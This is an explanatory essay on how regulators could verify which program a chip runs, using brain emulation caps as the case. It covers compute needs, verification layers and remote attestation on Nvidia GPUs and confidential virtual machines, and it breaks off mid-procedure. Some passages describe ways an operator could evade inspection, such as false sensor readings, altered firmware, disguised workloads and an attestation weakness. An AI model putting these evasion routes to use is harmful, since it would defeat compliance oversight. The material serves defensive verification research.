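# Proving or detecting which program a chip is running, with brain emulation as the test case

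## What a verifier needs to learn from a chip

A whole brain emulation is a computer model of one particular brain, detailed enough to behave as that brain would. The basic method, which Anders Sandberg of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute described in a paper quoted in the press article *Can software suffer?* (2014), is to scan a brain's structure in detail, build a software model from the scan and run the model on suitable hardware. This would not require understanding how the brain thinks. Hanson (1994), in *If Uploads Come First*, compared it to porting a program to a new machine, which a programmer can do without understanding the program. The modeller needs a good enough account of each small unit (a synapse, a cell or a cluster of cells), how its state changes as other units act on it, and which units connect to which. If those are right, the whole model should respond to inputs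 much as the original brain did.

An emulation starts from a mind file, the stored data that record the brain's connections, their strengths and their current state. Hanson pointed out that once a computer can read that state out cheaply, it can write the same state into a second computer while the first keeps running. The two minds start out identical and drift apart as their experiences differ. In *The Age of Em*, his later book on a society of emulations, they can afford to save an archive copy at least every five minutes of their own experienced time.

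No emulation of a human exists. In *Functional tests to guide complex “fidelity“ tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, Linssen and Koene (2025) see no fundamental obstacle to building one, but that does not mean anyone will soon. No law or treaty limits how many emulations may run, and no inspector checks chips for them. Even for AI, in which governments take an active interest, verification is not ready. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues judged that states could not verify rules on data-centre computation adopted today, but could after five years of serious effort.

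### Why some authors expect copying to need limits

The main worry is wages. Shulman and Bostrom (2020) observe in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* that software reproduces exactly and quickly wherever there is hardware to hold it. A skilled worker who exists as a mind file therefore costs about as much to duplicate as the computer that runs her. Hanson gives the example of a contract lawyer, who agrees to be copied if she thinks the copy's life would be worth living. If lawyers' wages are high enough, the copy can even borrow the price of its own hardware. Copying continues until wages fall to the lowest that any such lawyer will accept, and a handful of willing lawyers is enough to cause this. Shulman (2010) describes the same process in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*: new copies bid up the price of computing while wages plummet, until a wage just covers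 rented hardware, bandwidth and the like, which is too little for a human to live on. Hanson states two assumptions behind this conclusion in a passage from his book that a 2016 Econlib review reprints. Enough emulations must be willing to copy themselves, and they must not organise to avoid competing with one another.

Not everyone who makes this argument wants a cap. Hanson expected total wealth to rise, and thought politicians would do better to tax copies and compensate the losers than to forbid copying. Shulman feared that unrestrained competition would produce minds without anything humans value, but doubted that one country's rules could hold, because a rival without them might double its economy in weeks. *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?* (Eckersley and Sandberg, 2014) ties the danger to computer security. Emulation looks comparatively safe if owners can enforce property rights in processor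 time, and destabilising if thieves can easily take it. All of these positions face the same practical problem. A tax on copies needs a count of copies just as a cap does, and either one gives people a reason to hide some. Hanson expected covert copying under any ban, perhaps concealed by cryptography, and in io9's *What will life be like when digital brains outnumber humans?* he said that a minimum wage for emulations would tempt businesses to run hidden copies, so enforcement might have to be draconian.

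### What else the chips might be doing

The chips at issue are mostly accelerators, processors with thousands of small arithmetic units that work in parallel. Graphics processors are the most common kind. Accelerators today mainly do AI training, AI inference and scientific simulation. In training, the system repeatedly feeds examples through a model, measures the error and adjusts the model's numerical parameters to reduce it. The largest training runs use thousands of chips for months, and the chips must keep exchanging their adjustments. In inference, the finished model answers requests with its parameters fixed. In scientific simulation, the program models things like weather, molecules or airflow over a wing by advancing a set of equations through many small time steps.

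An emulation fits none of these categories neatly. It is a simulation in form, since it steps equations for neurons forward in time. But it also takes input and returns answers, as inference does, and it would presumably change its own connection strengths as it learned, which is closer to training. Nobody has run an emulation, so nobody has measured which of the three it would resemble to an outside observer. Nearly all the relevant measurements come from AI workloads, chiefly from 2026 studies of how to distinguish training from inference, so any conclusion about emulations extrapolates from those results.

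### Which program, what type, how much

The verifier is the regulator, inspector or treaty partner who wants to know what a chip runs. This involves three separate questions: which exact program is running, what type of program it is, and how much computation ran. It is easy to mistake an answer to one for an answer to the others.

If the hardware reports a reliable fingerprint of the program it has loaded, but the fingerprint matches nothing in the verifier's records, the verifier can recognize the same program when it is loaded again but cannot tell whether it models a thunderstorm or a person. Even with a match, the verifier may not learn much. A general-purpose brain simulator would run whatever mind file the user supplied, so a verifier who had identified the simulator but not its data would not know whether the brain was a mouse's or a human's, or how many copies were running.

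A verifier who knows what type of program a chip is running may still not know which program it is. For example, a verifier might conclude from a chip's power draw that it is doing AI inference, but not know which model is running or whether the rules permit it. This could matter more with emulations. A verifier who somehow knew that a rack of chips was simulating human neurons could not tell whether it was running a licensed emulation or a stolen copy of somebody.

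The amount of computation is the easiest of the three to estimate from outside, but it is the least informative. A thousand chips that ran at full capacity for a month may have trained a model, forecast the climate or hosted emulations. Even if the verifier knows the chips ran emulations, the total does not show how many. According to *The Age of Em*, the hardware cost of an emulation would be roughly proportional to its speed over a very wide range, so one copy at a thousand times human speed would use about the same computing power as a thousand copies at human speed. A cap on copies is therefore a different rule from a cap on computation, and inspectors cannot enforce one by measuring only the other.

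### Hashes and signatures

Two cryptographic tools come up in nearly every proposal for identifying which program a chip is running. The first, a hash function, takes a file of any length and returns a short string, 256 bits long for the widely used SHA-256. The same file always gives the same string, and changing one bit gives an unrelated string. Nobody knows a practical way to build a second file with the same string, or to recover an unpredictable file from its string. A verifier can therefore keep hashes of approved programs and use them to recognise those programs later, without ever holding the programs.

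Exact hash matching suits a list of permitted software, because anything off the list stands out. It does not work for a list of forbidden software, because a cheat need only change one irrelevant bit to avoid a match. It works even less well for mind files, because a running emulation constantly changes its own state, so a hash of the state saved at noon will not match the state a second later. A rule about copies of a person would need a looser notion of sameness than a hash can provide.

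A digital signature ties a message to the holder of a key. The signer keeps a private key secret and publishes a matching public one. The signer uses the private key and the hash of a message to compute a short string, and anybody with the public key can check that the private key signed exactly that message. The check does not show whether the message is true. Remote attestation, in which hardware signs a statement of the software it loaded, combines hashing and signing. Its reliability depends on who could have obtained the key or interfered with the loading.

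### Tenants and operators

What a cheater can tamper with depends on whether they own the chips or rent them. A tenant controls only the software and data that run on the chips. To hide an emulation, a tenant can rename it, encrypt its files, add useless calculations or imitate the activity pattern of a permitted job. The tenant can't tamper with the power meter, the network cables or the machine's low-level software, and the company that owns them may well be helping the verifier.

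An operator owns or controls the chips, so it can do everything a tenant can and also has physical access to the hardware. Operators can open a server, swap a sensor, feed false readings into a monitoring system, reroute a cable or install altered firmware (the permanent low-level software that starts the chip). They also choose what to tell the verifier. A method that reliably catches tenants may fail against an operator because it relies on readings that the operator produces. The operator may also have the backing of a government with an intelligence service. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) aim for methods that hold up against a state determined to conceal its violations. They call the party under inspection the Prover, a term from computer security, and the Prover may be a private institution or a government.

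### Declared and undeclared work

Their report divides the verifier's task into checking declared work and checking for undeclared work. Declared work is the computation that the operator reports, preferably through technology that keeps the details confidential. The verifier must establish that the models and outputs were produced as the operator claims, and then that the declared models, data and code have the properties the rule requires. Undeclared work is any computation the operator does not report. To check for it, the verifier must account for the use of every known data centre and satisfy itself that nobody has a hidden data centre or a large scattered collection of chips.

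The division also applies fairly well to emulations. An operator might declare an emulation as a fluid simulation, run a real fluid simulation as declared but use the leftover chips for an emulation, or run the emulation in a warehouse the verifier doesn't know about. An operator who wants to avoid discovery will cheat wherever the verifier is least likely to catch him, so, as Baker and colleagues observe, the scheme is about as strong as its weakest part. They add that this rule of thumb ignores small violations spread over several parts.

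To cover these tasks they propose six layers of verification, each largely independent of the rest.

| Layer | What it gives the verifier | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chip | Records of the chip's activity from the chip itself | Unsolved technical problems; possibly untrusted suppliers |
| Network taps | The data that chips send one another | Strongest versions need redesigned hardware beside the chip |
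| Analog sensors | Readings such as power use, to set against declared work | Unsolved technical problems; analysis likely needs separate trusted computers |
| Whistleblower programmes | Reports from staff | Depends on the number and loyalty of accomplices |
| Interviews of personnel | Staff accounts and their inconsistencies | Depends on how well accomplices lie |
| National intelligence | Human, cyber and signals intelligence | Adversarial, and hard for third parties to check |

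Baker and colleagues think any one of these, fully built, could verify compliance on its own. Their judgement rests on a literature review and 18 expert interviews, and their working paper has not been formally peer reviewed. They also say that the layers on and around the chip will probably remain possible to circumvent until much more research is done.

Scale is a more awkward limit for emulations. The six layers are meant for AI projects that use thousands of high-end chips for several months. For small jobs, Baker and colleagues expect only the chip's own security features and the network taps to have a chance of working, because both could expose the code and data directly. A small job's power use can fall within a sensor's margin of error, and the job needs so few people that there may be no whistleblower. Nobody knows precisely how much computing an emulation needs, so it is unclear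 whether one would count as a small job. If it would, a cap on the number of copies would lose four of the six layers.

### Detection rates and false alarms

Any method that infers which program a chip is running, rather than proving it, will miss some forbidden cases and wrongly flag some permitted ones. Its detection rate is the share of forbidden cases it flags, and its false-alarm rate is the share of permitted cases it flags. A single "accuracy" figure combines the two kinds of error and can be very misleading when forbidden cases are rare, as we hope hidden emulations are.

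Suppose a classifier detects 95% of forbidden jobs and wrongly flags 1% of innocent ones. If it examines 10,000 jobs, ten of them forbidden, it will flag nine or ten of the forbidden jobs and about a hundred innocent ones, so more than nine in ten flags will be wrong. If a fraction p of jobs is forbidden, the detection rate is d and the false-alarm rate is f, the share of flags that are correct is pd / (pd + (1 − p)f). When p is small, f dominates the result. An inspector who must visit a site or demand someone's source code after every flag will care more about a low false-alarm rate than about raising the detection rate by a few more points.

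Repeated checks can make up for weak detection if their results are independent. A test that catches a forbidden job only one day in ten would then have about a 96% chance of catching it at least once in thirty days. The results usually aren't independent when somebody is trying to hide the job, because a disguise that works on the first day will tend to work on the rest. In that case, thirty checks are little more likely to catch the job than one.

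## What a brain emulation would demand of the hardware

Whether a verifier could distinguish an emulation from other work depends on how many chips the emulation uses and what those chips do from moment to moment. Neuroscientists already run large spiking simulations, which model a brain as a network of neurons that send one another brief electrical pulses, called spikes, through junctions called synapses. Each synapse has a strength and a delay. An emulation built this way would presumably repeat the same cycle of calculations with more biological detail, so spiking simulations are the best available guide to what it would need.

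### One step of a spiking simulation

The simulation advances in steps, each of which stands for a fixed slice of biological time, typically 0.1 milliseconds. At the start of a step the program updates every neuron. In the simplest common model, the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, a single number V stands for the voltage across the cell's membrane. Incoming current pushes V up or down, and V leaks back towards a resting value. Over a step of length Δ the program computes

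V_new = V_rest + (V − V_rest) · e^(−Δ/τ) + R · I · (1 − e^(−Δ/τ)),

where I is the incoming current, R is the membrane's resistance and τ sets how fast the voltage leaks. If τ is 10 milliseconds, a neuron with no input loses about 1% of its distance from rest in each step. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, put the cost at 4 to 40 arithmetic operations per neuron for each simulated millisecond. The Hodgkin–Huxley model, which also tracks the opening and closing of the cell's ion channels, takes from a few hundred to well over a thousand. Researchers who want still more detail divide each neuron into compartments and solve such equations for every one.

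The program then compares each neuron's voltage with a threshold. If the voltage is above the threshold, the neuron has fired, and the program resets the voltage. Few neurons fire in any one step. *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs* (Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues, 2025) used a test network whose neurons fired about eight times a second, or once every 1,250 steps.

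Each spike must now reach its targets, many of which are on other chips. The message is small, little more than the number of the neuron that fired, but it may have to go to many places. Feng, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *CerebroSim*, measured this traffic in a model with as many neurons as a human brain, run on the Chinese supercomputer LineShine. Messages averaged 357 bytes, and each process (sixteen per machine) sent them to about 19,000 others on average. Network links approach full speed only with packets of several thousand bytes, so messages this small would use about 4% of a link's capacity if sent one at a time. CerebroSim bundles messages heading the same way. Because biological delays average 76 steps, it also sends messages before they are due, while the processors keep calculating.

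When a spike arrives, the receiving chip looks up the synapses that lead from the neuron that fired. It adds each synapse's strength to the input of its target neuron, to take effect after that synapse's delay. The arithmetic is simple, but the targets are scattered across memory, so the processor spends most of this stage waiting for data. If the model includes learning, the program must also write the changed strengths back to memory. Under a common rule, a synapse grows stronger when the sending neuron fires just before the receiving one, and weaker when the order is reversed.

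### Updating everything, or only what changes

A time-based simulation recalculates every neuron and synapse at every step, while an event-based one updates them only when a spike arrives. Simulating a human brain with 100 trillion synapses at normal speed, with 10,000 steps a second, would take 10^18 synapse updates a second. If each neuron fires eight times a second, an event-based simulation would make 8 × 10^14 spike deliveries a second instead, or 1,250 times fewer.

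Each LineShine processor has 32 gigabytes of fast memory, which it reads at about 4 terabytes a second, so reading all of it once takes 8 milliseconds. If a simulation filled this memory with synapses and read all of them in every 0.1-millisecond step, it would run at least 80 times slower than a real brain, however fast the processor's arithmetic was.

Event-based methods are hard to apply to Hodgkin–Huxley neurons, which change continuously, and in a densely connected network with heavy firing, the work of managing events can cancel the savings. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore also consider updating neurons at every step but synapses only when spikes arrive. They estimate that this still cuts total arithmetic by several orders of magnitude, because synapses account for most of it. Some chips are designed for event-based computation. Intel's Hala Point system, which uses such chips and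 is housed at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, has room for 1.15 billion neurons and 128 billion synapses.

The choice between time-based and event-based emulation would affect what a verifier sees. A time-based emulation would load its chips almost evenly, whatever the emulated person was doing, while the load of an event-based one would rise and fall with brain activity. Golosio and colleagues saw a similar effect in a model of macaque visual cortex, where running times varied with the amount of spiking.

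### From a worm to a human

Zanichelli and colleagues estimated the computing resources needed to run two brain emulation designs. The simpler design uses leaky integrate-and-fire neurons. The more detailed one uses Hodgkin–Huxley neurons with five compartments, and its synapses briefly strengthen or weaken with use. The table combines figures from their full text and web summary.

| Brain | Neurons | Operations per second | Memory | What limits a run |
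|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | 300 | Within reach of one modern GPU | Fits in one GPU | Nothing much |
| Fruit fly | About 140,000 | Within reach of one modern GPU | Fits in one GPU | Nothing much |
| Mouse | About 70 million | About 10^14, or 5–10 × 10^15 | 1–2 terabytes | Memory, then links between chips |
| Human | About 86 billion | About 10^19 | 1–3 petabytes | Memory and links between chips |

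The web summary's compute figure for the mouse is 50 to 100 times the full text's, possibly because the two count synapse updates differently. The mouse densities and volumes in the summary imply a little over 200 billion synapses. Updating all of them 10,000 times a second, at a few operations each, gives the higher figure, while the lower one may count only the synapses that spikes reach. Both versions give the same memory estimate, and memory is the limiting requirement. One of Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra GPUs could do the arithmetic at the lower figure, but each has only 288 gigabytes of memory, so holding the mouse emulation would take four to seven.

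These numbers are uncertain because nobody knows how much biological detail a faithful emulation needs. Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 roadmap gave a range for the human brain from 10^15 to 10^30 operations a second. Both of the 2025 designs also leave out the lasting changes in synapses that underlie long-term memory. Without them, an emulated lawyer could not remember a client she had met that morning, so an emulation useful for work would need more than the table gives.

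Zanichelli and colleagues are more confident that the bottleneck is moving data, both to and from memory and between chips. Over the past two decades, the peak arithmetic speed of chips has grown 3-fold every two years, compared with 1.6-fold for memory speed and 1.4-fold for the speed of links between chips. Each new generation of chips therefore relieves the bottleneck less than its peak arithmetic speed suggests.

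### The largest simulations so far

CerebroSim has 86 billion neurons, as many as a human brain, and 100 trillion synapses. It ran on 18,432 machines with 11.2 million processor cores and sustained 24 quadrillion operations a second. The machines' theoretical peak is about 2.2 quintillion, so the program used roughly 1% of their arithmetic capacity, which fits the view that memory and communication limit its speed. Feng and colleagues report that the core phase took just under 50 minutes in their scaling tests, but they give no ratio of running time to biological time, so the simulation's speed relative to a living brain is unclear.

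In CerebroSim, Feng and colleagues divided the brain into blocks, gave each block neurons in proportion to its grey matter in MRI scans, and used diffusion imaging to set the probability of a connection between blocks. A random-number generator picks the individual synapses, and their strengths never change, so the program doesn't emulate any particular person's brain. The program can rerun the generator from the same starting point to recreate the synapses whenever a spike needs them, instead of storing them. In a test on 144 machines, this and a more compact index cut memory use to 21.8% of the usual amount. An emulation probably couldn't save memory this way, because its synapses would record what one person had learned, and no short program is likely to regenerate them. CerebroSim's memory use is therefore a poor guide to how much memory an emulation would need.

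The simulations by Golosio and colleagues are smaller but store every synapse individually. They used NEST GPU, the graphics-processor version of a widely used brain simulator. Their largest run had 230 million neurons and 2.59 trillion synapses on 1,024 Nvidia A100 GPUs. They also simulated 32 visual areas of the macaque cortex, with 4.1 million neurons and 24 billion synapses, on 32 older V100 GPUs, which took about 15 seconds per second of activity. From their memory measurements, they extrapolate that JUPITER, a European exascale supercomputer, could hold 20 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses, but they have not run a network of that size.

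Adding biological detail to a simulation can increase the hardware it needs far more than adding neurons. Feng and colleagues cite a 2025 simulation of the whole mouse cortex, run on Japan's Fugaku supercomputer, that modelled 9 million neurons in biophysical detail. It used 145,728 machines, nearly eight times as many as CerebroSim, for about a ten-thousandth of the neurons. The machines differ, so the comparison is rough.

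CerebroSim also ran on general-purpose processor cores, without graphics processors. A rule that governed only AI accelerators would not have covered the largest brain simulation yet run.

### How many chips one emulation would fill

For a brain emulation, storage alone requires S × b / M chips, where S is the number of synapses, b is the number of bytes per synapse, and M is each chip's memory in bytes. At 4 bytes each, 100 trillion synapses would take 400 terabytes. Nvidia's H200, an accelerator common in AI data centres, has 141 gigabytes of memory, so storing the synapses would take about 2,800 of these chips.

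Four bytes per synapse is barely enough, because each synapse's entry must identify its target neuron as well as record its strength. Dividing 86 billion neurons among 2,800 chips puts about 30 million on each, and numbering that many takes 25 bits. That leaves 7 of the 32 bits for the strength, or 128 possible levels, and none for the delay or for learning. Using more bytes per synapse would raise the number of chips in direct proportion.

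| Bytes per synapse | What they might hold | Total storage | H200s needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Coarse strength only, with the wiring stored some cheaper way | 100 terabytes | 700 |
| 4 | Target and coarse strength | 400 terabytes | 2,800 |
| 8 | Target and strength at 32 bits each | 800 terabytes | 5,700 |
| 16 | Delay and variables for learning as well | 1,600 terabytes | 11,300 |
| 25 | Everything, including the simulator's working space | 2,500 terabytes | 17,700 |

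Existing software sits near the bottom of the table. NEST GPU fitted 2.53 billion synapses into a GPU with 64 gigabytes, which is at most 25 bytes per synapse including overheads. CerebroSim's full model needed at least 4,608 machines with 576 gigabytes each, or up to 27 bytes per synapse. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate 1 to 3 petabytes for a human brain, or 10 to 30 bytes per synapse. An emulation of that size would need between 7,000 and 21,000 H200s. The neurons need little memory by comparison. Even with twenty 32-bit numbers per neuron, all 86 billion would fit on about 50 chips.

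The number of synapses is uncertain too. Golosio and colleagues estimate that 35 trillion connections is about a tenth of the human cortex's total, which implies about 350 trillion in the cortex alone. At 4 bytes each, those connections would fill the memory of 9,900 H200s.

At thousands of chips, an emulation would be large enough for most of the verification layers that Baker and colleagues proposed. Its estimated power use also suggests a large job. *Fast Algorithms for Spiking Neural Network Simulation with FPGAs* (2024) reports a simulation on a reprogrammable chip that used at most 9 to 21 billionths of a joule per synaptic event (one spike arriving at one synapse). If 100 trillion synapses each received eight spikes a second at that energy per event, the emulation would draw 7 to 17 megawatts. This is a very long extrapolation from a small model on one chip, and more specialised hardware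 might need much less power.

An operator could shrink the footprint in at least two ways. An operator who accepted a slow emulation could use few accelerators and keep most of the emulation in ordinary, slower memory, which makes up 512 of every 576 gigabytes in LineShine's machines. Copies might also share storage, with a program storing the synapses that two copies have in common once and keeping only the differences for each. Nobody has built such a system, but if it worked, an inspector could infer little about the number of copies running from the amount of memory in use.

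### The expected signature

One can guess from the steps of a simulation how an emulation would look to an observer who saw only the chip's activity. The emulation column below extrapolates from spiking simulations and describes a biophysical emulation, which solves equations for neurons and synapses. The other two columns describe common practice with large language models.

| | Biophysical emulation (expected) | AI training | AI inference |
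|---|---|---|---|
| Step length | 0.1 ms of brain time, so 10,000 steps a second at normal speed | Often a second or more | Typically tens of milliseconds for each word or word fragment |
| Memory traffic | Many short, scattered reads; scattered writes if it learns | Long, regular reads and writes | Long, regular reads, few writes |
| Communication between chips | Constant stream of tiny, uneven messages | Large, regular exchanges at every step | Little for small models; regular exchanges within a group of chips for large ones |
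| Arithmetic format | Probably 32-bit, perhaps 64-bit or 16-bit | Mostly 16-bit, some 8-bit | 16-bit, 8-bit or lower |
| Optimizer update | None while running | At every step | None |

In AI training, an optimizer adjusts the model's parameters, usually all in one pass at the end of a step. If an emulation learned, its synapses would change too, but each would respond to the spikes of the two neurons it joins, so the writes to memory would be continuous and irregular. Before an emulation runs, though, engineers may have to fit its parameters to recordings of the original brain. Zanichelli and colleagues describe simulators that do this by gradient descent, the method behind most AI training. An emulation project could therefore look very much like AI training during the fitting phase, though the finished emulation would not.

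The arithmetic format is a weaker clue because designers have a lot of freedom in choosing it. Zanichelli and colleagues, for example, assume 16-bit operations when estimating computing power but 32-bit numbers for the stored state. The steps would be far too short for most power readings to distinguish. If the emulation ran at normal speed, a sensor that took a reading every tenth of a second would average a thousand steps into each reading.

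The prediction remains untested, because there seems to be no published comparison of a spiking simulation's power draw with that of AI workloads. Researchers have measured the power draw of spiking simulations to work out their efficiency. The closest measurements to those a verifier might collect are in *Fast and Flexible Spiking Network Simulations on Massively Distributed On-Chip Memory Accelerators* (2026). The researchers read the power of each chip every 0.1 seconds while simulating fifteen minutes of brain activity on IPUs, accelerators that keep their memory on the chip. They added up the readings to calculate the energy per synaptic event, but a verifier would need the sequence of readings, which is lost in the total.

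Other measurements are coarser. In the FPGA work, the sensor sampled so slowly that the researchers estimated energy by multiplying the maximum power (44.9 watts for the whole board) by the running time. *Real-Time Cortical Simulation on Neuromorphic Hardware* (2019) used the brain-inspired SpiNNaker machine. A camera photographed an electricity meter at the start and end of each run, and the researchers assumed constant power during it. *Constructive community race* (2025) compares many simulators running the same model of a small patch of cortex, and one of the estimates it cites for a GPU simulation counts only the GPU's own power. A verifier could not learn from any of these measurements whether the power draw of a spiking simulation has a recognisable rhythm.

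### Why "emulation" names no single signature

Even good measurements of spiking simulations would cover only one way of building an emulation. A biophysical emulation has much in common with weather and molecular simulations, so an observer would probably classify it as scientific computing, if they had a category that fit it.

Engineers could instead train an artificial neural network to reproduce how a neuron or a whole brain region responds to its inputs, and run the trained networks in place of the equations. Zanichelli and colleagues describe early work of this kind on the worm. Simeon and colleagues trained several types of network on recordings from 284 worms, and the best could predict neural activity for up to about 20 seconds, without modelling behaviour or what the worms sensed. Even for the worm, highly predictive models might need almost ten times as many recordings as exist,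 so the method is not currently a faster way to reach a human emulation.

If it did succeed, the chips would be multiplying large, dense tables of fixed numbers, so their activity would look like AI inference, such as a language model answering a question. AI accelerators are built for this, so an operator would have a commercial reason to prefer such a design even with nothing to hide.

Zanichelli and colleagues reserve the word "emulation" for models that reproduce the brain's internal causal dynamics, and call a model that only matches the brain's outputs a "simulation". On their account, a single large network trained to act like a person would not be an emulation, but a model that replaced each neuron separately and kept the real wiring might be. A government worried about wages would have little use for the distinction, since either kind of model could do the person's job. It might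 well write its rule to cover both, and its inspectors would then be looking for at least two different patterns of activity.

Hybrid designs make these patterns even harder to distinguish. A designer might use equations for the most important neurons and trained networks for the rest, or run the synapses on event-based chips and the neurons on GPUs. An operator could choose among these designs to evade the verifier's methods, and the main drawbacks would be slower emulation and a need for more hardware.

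## How a chip proves which software was loaded

Remote attestation identifies software by its hash, so it does not depend on how an emulation behaves. As a machine starts, a protected part of its hardware hashes each piece of software before that software runs, and signs the result with a key that the machine's owner should be unable to read. A remote verifier can check the signature and compare the hashes with those of programs it knows. Companies use this technique to keep compromised laptops off their networks, and cloud customers use it to check a rented server before sending it confidential data. The variety of possible emulation designs would also matter less, because a program that runs a set of equations can be hashed as easily as one that runs a trained network. But the verifier must already know the program's hash and trust the hardware that signs the report.

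### The parties to an attestation

*Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, 2023), published as RFC 9334 by the Internet Engineering Task Force, the internet standards body, sets out the usual vocabulary. The device being checked is the Attester, and the signed statements it sends are Evidence. A Verifier checks the Evidence and passes its findings to a Relying Party, who decides how to act on them. The Verifier depends on an Endorser, usually the manufacturer, to vouch that the device measures software correctly and guards its key, and on a Reference Value Provider to supply the hashes that approved software should produce.

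Under a cap on emulations, the operator's server would be the Attester, the chip maker would be the Endorser, and whoever reviewed the emulation software would be the Reference Value Provider. The regulator, which would ordinarily be called the verifier, would be the Relying Party. It could check the Evidence itself or use a service that Intel or Nvidia runs. If it used the service, it would be trusting the company's judgement as well as its chips.

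A program cannot prove its own identity by reporting its hash, because a tampered copy could report the hash of the genuine program. Birkholz and colleagues therefore separate the software being checked from the part of the device that measures it and signs the result. The two must be isolated enough that the software cannot alter the part that measures it.

### Measured boot and the hash chain

A computer starts in stages, and each stage loads the next. In one of the RFC's examples, code in read-only memory starts a small loader, which starts the core of the operating system. In measured boot, each stage hashes the next one before handing over control. The read-only code records the loader's hash before the loader runs, so the loader cannot hide it. The operating system can then hash an application before starting it. Nothing measures the read-only code, so the verifier has to trust the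 manufacturer's claims about it.

Measured boot records what software loads but does not block any of it. Secure boot is a separate check that refuses any software without an approved signature, and many machines use both.

The record typically goes into a register that software can add to but cannot overwrite. The register starts at a fixed value, usually zero, and the hardware changes it by one rule:

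new value = H(old value ‖ new measurement),

where H is the hash function and ‖ means that one string follows the other. If the firmware, loader and operating system have hashes m₁, m₂ and m₃, the register ends at

R₃ = H(H(H(0 ‖ m₁) ‖ m₂) ‖ m₃).

A verifier who knows the three hashes can repeat the calculation and compare the results. Suppose an operator swaps in a false loader that will later start an emulation. Its hash differs from m₂, so the register holds a different value before the false loader runs. The false loader can add further measurements, but it would need an input that hashes to R₃ to bring the register to that value, and nobody knows a practical way to find one. Restarting the machine clears the register, but then the firmware measures the loader again.

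The machine usually also sends a log of the individual measurements, so the verifier can see where a mismatch arose. The log needs no separate protection, because a log with a false entry would not reproduce the register's value.

### The key, the certificates and the random number

Nvidia publishes few details of how its GPUs produce a signed report. In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) reconstructed the process for the H100, the H200's predecessor, by reading Nvidia's patents and intercepting traffic between its software and the chip.

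Each chip leaves the factory with a unique secret key burned into its fuses, and Nvidia issues a certificate for the matching public key. At startup the chip combines the secret key with measurements of its firmware to derive an attestation key, which it uses to sign reports. A report contains 64 records, each with the hash of one component, such as a piece of firmware or a configuration setting. It also lists the driver and firmware versions.

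The checking software then checks a chain of five certificates. The fused key signs the attestation key's certificate, and Nvidia's provisioning authority signs the fused key's certificate. The chain continues through a certificate for the chip model to Nvidia's root certificate. The software uses its own stored copy of the root, because a compromised driver might supply a false one, and checks with an Nvidia server whether Nvidia has revoked any certificate in the chain. If the signatures are valid, it downloads Nvidia's signed reference files for those versions of the driver and firmware and compares the hashes with the permitted values. Any mismatch means the GPU is not in the expected state.

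An operator could try to cheat by saving a valid report and sending it again later, when the machine is running something else. To prevent this, the verifier sends a fresh random number, called a nonce, and the chip includes it in the signed report. The right nonce shows that the chip signed the report after the verifier chose the number, but the measurements in the report may date from a boot months earlier. Birkholz and colleagues also point out that the device's state may change immediately after it signs. A verifier who wants evidence about later states has to request new reports, but Nvidia describes the exchange as typically a one-time event at startup.

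### Attesting a processor and a GPU together

Nvidia's protected mode works only with a main processor that has a trusted execution environment (TEE), a hardware-isolated area that the machine's owner should be unable to read or alter. On servers, the TEE is usually a confidential virtual machine. A virtual machine is a software-defined computer that may share a physical server with others, and the software that manages the server can normally read everything inside it. In a confidential virtual machine, the processor encrypts the memory with a key that the managing software never holds. Intel's version is called TDX and AMD's is called SEV-SNP.

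The operator assigns the GPU to the confidential virtual machine. The GPU and the driver inside the virtual machine then agree on a shared secret, from which they derive the keys that protect the traffic between them. The GPU also blocks access from the rest of the server. When Gu and colleagues scanned the H100's control registers from outside with the protection on, 99.78% of their reads returned zero. They also found that some information sent with commands is unencrypted, so an attacker who controls the server could make the GPU skip, repeat or reorder some management commands. Gu and colleagues could not assess the path that customers' programs use, because Nvidia keeps that software closed.

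The verifier now needs two reports, one from the processor about the virtual machine and one from the GPU about its firmware. Nvidia's checking service accepts both in a single bundle. Intel combines two independent checks in one workflow, its own for the virtual machine and Nvidia's for the GPU.

The driver is a weak point between the two reports. According to a reply in the Nvidia forum thread *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, the GPU's measurements cover its fuses, the firmware stored on the board and the firmware that the driver loads onto it, but Nvidia's attestation does not check the main driver directly. Google Cloud's *Confidential VM attestation* therefore advises customers to turn on secure boot in the virtual machine, so that it loads only drivers with an approved signature. Even a perfect GPU report gives little assurance if an attacker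 controls the virtual machine.

| Scheme | What the hardware measures | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Intel TDX | The virtual machine's initial contents, plus four registers that its software can extend later | Anything the software does not choose to measure |
| AMD SEV-SNP | The virtual machine's initial memory and launch settings | Anything loaded afterwards, unless the virtual machine adds its own measuring software |
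| Nvidia GPU | Firmware, fuses and configuration | The main driver, and the customer's programs and data |

The GPU's report can show that the chip is genuine and properly configured, but not what it is calculating. The fields in Nvidia's *GPU Claims* include the nonce, the hardware model, the secure-boot and debugging settings, and whether the reference files match. Evidence of which program the customer is running has to come from the virtual machine. Nvidia's *Appendix A. Validated Configuration Profile Template* lists the hash and signature of the customer's software separately from the reference values for the processor and GPU.

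A large emulation would need many of these reports. Nvidia offers a mode for the H100 and H200 that places eight GPUs and the four switches connecting them inside one virtual machine. The attestation covers the switches too, but the mode leaves the links between GPUs unencrypted for speed. On the earlier estimate of 7,000 to 21,000 H200s, an emulation would fill 875 to 2,625 eight-GPU servers. Birkholz and colleagues describe composite devices, in which a lead Attester collects Evidence from the others and forwards it. An emulation program could perhaps do the same across servers, with each server checking its neighbours' reports before exchanging spikes with them. Nobody has shown this at such a scale. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists TEEs that span many machines and GPUs among the open research problems for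 AI.

### A licensed emulation and one mind file

Suppose a regulator licenses one copy of one emulated lawyer. With current methods, an attested start might go like this:

1. The regulator reviews the emulation program, builds it from its source code and records the hash of the result, P. It also records the hash of the lawyer's mind file, M₀.
2. The operator starts a confidential virtual machine that contains the program. The processor measures the contents, and the virtual machine checks the GPU's report.
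3. The regulator sends a nonce, N.
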